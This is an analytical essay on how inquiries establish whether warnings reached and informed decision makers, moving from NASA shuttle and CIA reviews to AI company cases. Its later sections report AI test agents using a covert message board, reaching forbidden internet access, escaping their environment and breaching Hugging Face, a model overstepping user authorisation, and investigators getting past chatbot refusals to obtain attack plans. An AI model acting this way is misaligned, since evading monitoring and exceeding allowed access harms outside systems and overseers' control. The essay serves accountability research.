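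Kerr and colleagues also found that the agencies had been largely accurate about how the war would develop and how Iraq's ethnic and tribal factions would react. They called the assessments of Iraq after Saddam Hussein particularly insightful, but concluded that these had "little or no impact on policy deliberations".

This finding does not show where the process failed. Officials may never have received the assessments, or may have left them unread, misunderstood them, or considered and rejected them. The published review does not trace any assessment to a particular reader, and says only that policymakers "apparently" paid little attention. Finding out whether an official overruled the analysts for stated reasons would require that official's papers.

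Kerr and colleagues also report that analysts sometimes thought several people had confirmed a claim when only one had made it, because the agencies' reports described the same secret source in different ways. Reviewers can make the same error. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, summarises five reviews from the 1990s, most of which recommended that analysts work more closely with policymakers. Their agreement is weaker evidence because Kerr belonged to two of the panels, and Davis belonged to a third and testified before a fourth.

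One of these reviews, by a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, told senior policymakers in 1998 that they were obliged to ask analysts probing questions. Four years later, when Rumsfeld was secretary of defense, some analysts took repeated questions about Iraq as pressure to change their answers. The commission's advice was sensible, but a reader cannot tell from a transcript of persistent questioning alone whether an official wanted to understand an assessment or to change it.

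### Four reviews of one crisis

Holland's *The Politics of Postmortems* compares four secret reviews of the CIA's performance before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, whereas the inquiries described so far each had one set of authors. The agency had no firm evidence of the Soviet missiles until 15 October, more than a month after they had arrived and only days before it judged some of them ready for use. The public nevertheless regarded its performance as a triumph.

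In September 1962, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, an error that would embarrass the analysts. The same month, the White House and the State Department in effect made the CIA cut back its spy flights over the island just as the missiles were arriving, a mistake that would embarrass President Kennedy.

Two internal CIA reviews agreed closely on both points. A third, coordinated among the intelligence agencies, glossed over the gap in the flights. In the fourth, the President's advisory board found a nearly catastrophic failure and blamed the CIA alone. Holland concludes that each review's main findings depended on who wrote it, when, and for whom.

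The agreement between the two CIA reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. The CIA had good reason to point out that others had restricted its flights, and its Inspector General had read and commented on the earlier review. The CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* criticizes Holland and a co-author for relying too much on reports and prepared testimony in their account of the gap in the flights, though the CIA is not a neutral judge of that.

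Reviewers can also reach wrong conclusions because their files lack crucial facts. To end the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A Pentagon study drew the wrong conclusions because its authors did not know of this deal, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022). Interviewing more people who did not know of it either would only have made them more confident.

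Reviewers sometimes have too little time. In 1963 the CIA's director asked four consultants to examine how the intelligence agencies made their estimates. One couldn't serve because he was given the wrong kind of contract. The other three met for three days in July, exchanged drafts, and met once more. The CIA's *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process* (1963) says that no thorough investigation was possible in so short a period.

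Blame puts pressure on everyone involved. Smith's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how Sherman Kent, whose office had produced the mistaken September estimate, published a defence of its reasoning in 1964. Investigators can also commit themselves too early. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that William Rogers, chairman of the Challenger Commission, called the decision process "clearly flawed" after three days of testimony about the unheeded warnings, months before the Commission published its findings. He may well have been right, but any member who came to doubt his view would have had to contradict the chairman in public. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the final report singled out Marshall and Mulloy for especially harsh criticism.

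Engineers who gave the warning can also be blamed. The design expert Edward Tufte later argued that Thiokol's charts did not clearly show the link between cold and damage. *Representation and Misrepresentation* objects that he judged the engineers without being sure of his facts. When managers do not respond to a warning in an assessment, the reason could likewise be that it was badly expressed or that they did not want to hear it.

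### Designing a better review

An inquiry must be independent of everyone it might blame. The President's advisory board was independent of the CIA but not of the President. A safety team that reviews a failed release will tend to find that the executives ignored it, and a chief executive's staff will tend to find that the testers were unclear. A company would do better to choose a reviewer who answers to neither, with enough time and the power to see messages as well as final reports.

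An inquiry can establish much more when it has access to drafts and raw messages. The Columbia board could show which caveat disappeared between 7 and 8 o'clock because it had the slides from the first meeting and a transcript of the second. If it had seen only the managers' final conclusion, it would have had to rely on memories, which hindsight distorts. Publishing the evidence with the findings also helps. The Rogers Commission printed long extracts from the testimony alongside its conclusions, so readers can see where the witnesses disagreed.

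Those extracts also show a weakness in its method. Many Challenger witnesses testified in public and had heard one another. The launch director had been in the room all week, and Mulloy answered points that another witness had made the day before. The Commission's staff interviewed some people separately, which was better. At an AI company, an investigator should take statements before the company meets to discuss what went wrong.

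Reviewing successful flights would have helped NASA most, since both the Challenger and Columbia accidents had precursors on flights that landed safely. Marshall's booster managers did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted Aldrich. Foam had also come off the tank on a flight three months before Columbia's last. Managers recorded the foam loss as an "action" rather than as a more serious in-flight anomaly, and approved the next launch with little argument. Investigators reviewing these earlier flights could have asked who knew about the damage while there was still time to act, and before people were looking for someone to blame for seven deaths.

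### From reach to outcome

These inquiries were best at establishing whom the warnings reached. For both shuttles, the investigators could identify who received a warning, who did not, and often the conversation after which it was no longer passed on. The published reviews on Iraq show what the public did not learn, but they are much vaguer about which officials read what.

Understanding was harder to establish, and the best evidence was the questions people had asked at the time. On 22 January, Ham asked by e-mail whether NASA could say that no lost foam could endanger a shuttle. Austin began his reply with "NO" and explained how it could. The Columbia board concluded that the key managers had understood the general danger. It had no such evidence that Ham understood the weakness of Crater, because nobody at the 24 January meeting had asked about it. She may have misunderstood the analysis,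 but the summary she received also left out its most important caveat, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

Readers can tell whether people used a warning only if those people gave reasons. Mulloy did, so a reader can see that he considered Thiokol's argument and rejected it, even if he was wrong. Ham's reasons are harder to establish. According to notes the Board obtained, she said the photographs were not worth pursuing because NASA could do nothing about any damage they revealed. The Board also thought she was worried about delaying the next launch, partly because she had called the case for flying after the earlier foam loss "lousy", but someone worried about safety could have written the same thing. The Board later described managers' attitudes as "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic", a judgement about their character that is harder to check than a timeline.

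Records tend to show more clearly whether people acted on a warning than whether they understood it. After finding serious damage to a seal in 1985, NASA placed a constraint on later launches, so they could not go ahead until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The Rogers Commission could establish this from the paperwork, and it learned that Moore and Aldrich had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

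None of the inquiries could prove what would have happened if the warning had got through. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed decision makers would have launched Challenger. Lucas agreed that he would have objected if he had had "the advantage" of the testimony he heard that week, which nobody had on the night of the decision. Before the Columbia board's report appeared, its chairman was unhappy with how NASA had decided not to get photographs, though according to Furniss it was unknown whether they would have changed the outcome of the mission.

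## What is known about AI release decisions

The evidence about decisions at AI companies is weaker than what the Rogers Commission had, because the commission could question NASA's managers, read their files and publish what they said. Evidence about AI companies comes from sources such as testimony in a lawsuit about something else, a company's report on its own failure, or anonymous employees' statements to a newspaper. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which has been through a boardroom revolt, a public trial and a breach of another company's systems.

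### What OpenAI's directors knew

In 2022 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and a safety committee that the company shared with Microsoft reviewed changes to its models. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account of that period by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. That winter, Altman told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft had run in India without the committee's approval.

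If this account is right, accurate information failed to reach OpenAI's directors, as it had failed to reach Aldrich at NASA. Aldrich heard nothing about Thiokol's objections, whereas the directors were given wrong information about the three features. A director who hears that a safety committee has approved something has no obvious reason to ask for the committee's papers. Even from an accurate message, the directors would have learned only that the committee had agreed, not what it had found or how sure it was. The account does not show that the directors made a bad decision, since the committee's job was to approve features and the directors' job was to supervise Altman.

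Hagey relied on insiders, and Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so the account needed other evidence to support it. Sworn testimony from several of the people involved provided some in May 2026, in federal court in Oakland. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and his lawyers wanted to show that the board had been unable to control its chief executive.

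Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026), as she had said in a 2024 interview (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. She now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner and Zilis were talking about the launch rather than a test result, but directors who hear of a launch only after it has happened cannot have weighed any assessment of the product beforehand.

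Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony deserves more weight than that of the directors who dismissed him, because she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed them to justify their decision. She was also describing a conversation she had taken part in. However, she had helped to document Altman's conduct before the dismissal, and she now runs a rival AI company.

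Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in India. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine there before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* instead reports that she described a decision to launch test versions of ChatGPT through the partnership with Microsoft, without prior approval. If Microsoft acted alone, OpenAI's executives may have had no assessment to consider and no decision to make, but if they agreed to the launch, they bypassed their own reviewers.

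Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed reliable procedures before the technology became more powerful. By her account, the decision was made without an assessment and still ended well. Such decisions usually go unexamined. The public learned of this one through the directors' quarrel with Altman and Musk's lawsuit, not because anyone had been hurt.

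David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point as an expert witness for Musk, paid $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His reply follows the decision analysts' principle of judging a decision separately from its outcome. Because he was commenting on assumed facts, his testimony is not evidence that the event took place.

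OpenAI's main reply came in 2024, when Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said a review had concluded that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse* quotes his statement. The statement addresses why the directors dismissed Altman, but not whether he had given them false information about safety reviews. Toner's explanation is partly compatible with it, since she also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board and blamed a long pattern of dishonesty. Altman testified at the trial, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports.

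OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her opinion, OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's own AI company, xAI. *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test* (AIChief) calls this opinion speculative. Even if she was right, OpenAI could still have skipped a review.

The jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict is not a finding on what Altman told the board. The testimony remains the best public evidence of what he told them. Several witnesses said under oath that information about launches and reviews had not reached the people who were supposed to have it, or had reached them in a false form. But each witness had some reason to favor or oppose Altman, and the committee's own records would be better evidence than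 anyone's memory. The events are also more than three years old, and OpenAI has since changed its directors and procedures.

### Who saw the warnings before the breach

Before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI staff had to decide whether to stop a test, not whether to release a model. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to publish. But a model that gets out of its test environment has demonstrated a dangerous capability, whether or not anyone has scored it, so one can still ask who learned of it, how they interpreted it and what they did.

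Most of the evidence comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August and from its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the rules forbade | Agents went on reaching the internet in June |
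| 27 June | On-call security staff | An alert, which they traced to agents in a cyber evaluation that were using the message board and moving through the network | The staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | After an outage, signs that someone had gained administrator control of a shared software service | They rebuilt the service with tighter controls, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
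| 19–20 July | Security staff | A new alert about suspicious activity | They linked it to the breach of 11–13 July and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. But on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the outage investigation began. The leaders either did not receive this information or did not see why it mattered.

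OpenAI's wording fits both explanations, that the alert did not reach the people who needed it and that the people who saw it did not understand it. OpenAI's shorter account says the broader implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood", which suggests that understanding was at least part of the problem. To distinguish between the two explanations, an investigator would need the record of the June alert, a list of the people who opened it before 7 July, and any questions they asked.

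The decision of 27 June is different because the warning reached the people on duty and they considered how to respond. OpenAI's account of that day includes their advice but not their reasons. They may have thought that agents in a hacking test were bound to behave like hackers. That would have been an understandable mistake before July, and readers who know about the breach will probably find the danger more obvious than it was at the time. A reviewer would want to know how many similar alerts the same staff had handled that month, and whether they had the authority to stop the evaluation or only to advise.

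OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Journalists slightly changed the company's account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, makes the admission stronger by saying that the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. Metz and Stone write that OpenAI "knew" of the internet access in late May, although the company says only that an internal team had observed it. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI disallowed the access after people noticed it in May. According to OpenAI, the access was already disallowed when the team saw it, so Engadget's readers would wrongly believe that the company had acted on the first warning. OpenAI's original report is therefore a better source for judging its response.

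Some of the agents' activity apparently went unnoticed at the time. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters he had found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site from 13 May. Two outside experts agreed that the activity looked like the work of OpenAI's agents, though there was no sign that this early attempt had led to a breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found.

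Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the agents in May could have prevented the larger attack. That is possible, but someone would have had to act on the warning. The on-call staff caught suspicious activity in June, but the evaluation continued.

### Two employees' emails

The *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach, and before any of these alerts. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. DT Next ran the article in India as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

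The executives replied to the warning with a reason for going ahead, so they did not quite ignore it. But refusing to act on a warning counts as using it only if the refusal responds to the finding. As the newspaper describes it, the reply was about the release schedule and did not claim that the monitoring was good enough or that the risk was worth taking. The executives therefore seem much more likely to have set the warning aside than to have weighed it. The complete emails might change that judgement.

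The evidence is stronger than an anonymous complaint because the journalists saw messages and spoke to employees, but weaker than published documents because outsiders can't check what the newspaper left out. The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

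Formally, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee accepts the risk of a release. But according to employees, Altman was not closely involved in day-to-day security decisions, many of which were made by Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. An investigator who checked only whether the warnings had reached Altman might therefore miss the people who decided how closely to watch the tests.

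OpenAI has given the two employees some indirect support. It says that if its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the gap in monitoring that the employees complained about mattered. The claim is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had also improved its monitoring using what it learned from its investigation, and a monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident.

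OpenAI's plan for future incidents addresses both whether findings reach the right people and whether those people act on them. The company intends to define which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must take part in the response, and who can pause a test or approve its restart. Early evidence on whether it will carry out the plan is mixed. OpenAI did expand its monitoring, but in September it disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a retrospective review had found other unauthorised access that had gone undetected. It then paused training of its most advanced models.

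Outsiders have examined only part of this history. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the breach, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it excludes the team's observation in May, the June alert and the response to the outage, when people at OpenAI had their best chances to intervene. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of those events, though the company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped it validate key findings.

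### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports her explanation that a model that always stops at the edge of its instructions may give up too easily, while one that persists may go too far. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models, but OpenAI judged that it overstepped too often.

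This is the clearest recent case in which a company has said that its own findings about a model stopped a release. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to publish the model in October, so the decision can be compared with an earlier plan. In explaining the decision, OpenAI also named a particular behaviour and acknowledged an advantage of the model, as one would expect if the decision makers had weighed the results. If the explanation is accurate, they received the finding and used it.

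However, the finding was about how the model behaved, not whether it could enable serious harm. The case therefore shows that safety tests can stop a release, but not that dangerous-capability assessments do. The evidence on dangerous-capability assessments is that OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and this also rests on the company's own account.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. It had just paused training, and it had disclosed the week before that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was two days away. A company in that position might have postponed a launch even if the test results had been good. Jain's statement did not include the scores or the minimum OpenAI would have accepted, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would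 have made the same decision without these other pressures.

An investigator could learn more from the launch schedule and the dates the results arrived. If executives dropped the October date within a day or two of seeing the tests, and before newspapers were asking about the government websites, the test results would be the better explanation. Outside pressure would be the better explanation if executives had both good and bad results for weeks and changed the date only when the criticism began.

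Withholding a model from public release removes the risk of misuse by customers, but employees may still use it, and testers may still run it with its safeguards switched off. The prototype behind the Hugging Face breach was never on sale. To judge whether OpenAI acted consistently on the finding, a reviewer would also have to ask what limits it placed on GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company.

### When outsiders find the problem

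A security flaw should be an easier test of whether a company acts on what it is told than an ambiguous capability result, because the finder and the company can usually agree on what a fix would look like. The *Times* describes two reports that outside researchers made to OpenAI, both of which ran into problems.

In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. It used OpenAI's official programme for such reports, but nothing happened. The right engineers saw the report only after Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and some friends who worked at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and acknowledged it in its public release notes, so anyone can check part of the company's response. A researcher without friends at OpenAI would have had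 only the official channel, which had failed to get the report to the right engineers.

Researchers at a security company called Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500, and says it acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. An irritated first reply may make other researchers less willing to report flaws, even if it doesn't delay the repair.

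In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced plans for terrorist attacks in less than 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. In one test, the chatbot at first refused a request for details, but the investigators got around the refusal. The GAO noted that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

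In the GAO's report, the four developers largely said that they were continuing to refine their products. That answer includes no specific fault, repair or date, so a later reviewer could not tell whether the companies had kept their word. The NTSB, by contrast, expects recipients of its recommendations to say what they will do and by when.

The GAO's findings also don't show how the companies decided to release their models. Executives may have known that determined users could get round the safeguards and accepted that risk, for reasons a reviewer might find sensible or reckless. Or they may have believed the safeguards would hold. To find out which, someone would have to read the assessments they received before the launch. The tests also took place in the spring, and by November developers had replaced many of the models that were available during testing.

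### What the public record leaves out

Cases like these become public when something goes wrong, someone sues, or a company chooses to announce them. If an executive reads an assessment, asks good questions and orders a stronger filter, people outside the company will probably never hear of it. The same is true if she doesn't read the assessment and the model does no harm. Counting the known successes and failures therefore wouldn't show how often assessments change decisions.

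Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. OpenAI dominates the public record partly because Musk's lawsuit exposed its internal disputes and partly because its agents were involved in the largest known number of incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, told the *Times* that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, though he added that its competitors were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. These disclosures do not necessarily show whether executives had earlier warnings or how they handled them.

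Companies also control when much of the evidence appears. Reuters found that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after others had reported them publicly, so a reviewer who relied on company announcements would have learned of them late.

Official inquiries could fill some of the gaps. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company over the breach (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The request to preserve documents may prove the most useful of these steps for establishing who knew what, because investigators could check OpenAI's account of what its leaders had not seen against the messages and alerts from May to July.

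Hearings have so far been a poorer source. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Altman declined an invitation to testify before Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. Hawley used the hearing to argue that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Such a rule would give companies a reason to take warnings seriously, but a court could award damages for the harm without establishing whether anyone had understood the June alert. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans a hearing on AI risks for early 2027.

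A lawsuit might produce more evidence. The day before Hawley's hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach. It is asking for a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems, not for money. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes forward, the group's lawyers may be able to demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath, as Musk's lawyers did.

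Even complete files might not show what the decision makers understood. Toner and Murati testified more than two years after the events they described. OpenAI's description of what its leaders failed to see in July also came later, and Jain explained a decision without showing what the person who made it knew about the tests. None of this evidence includes a decision maker's own explanation of a finding, recorded before the decision. OpenAI's planned incident procedure could create such a record if the people allowed to pause a test also had to write down what they thought the alert meant.
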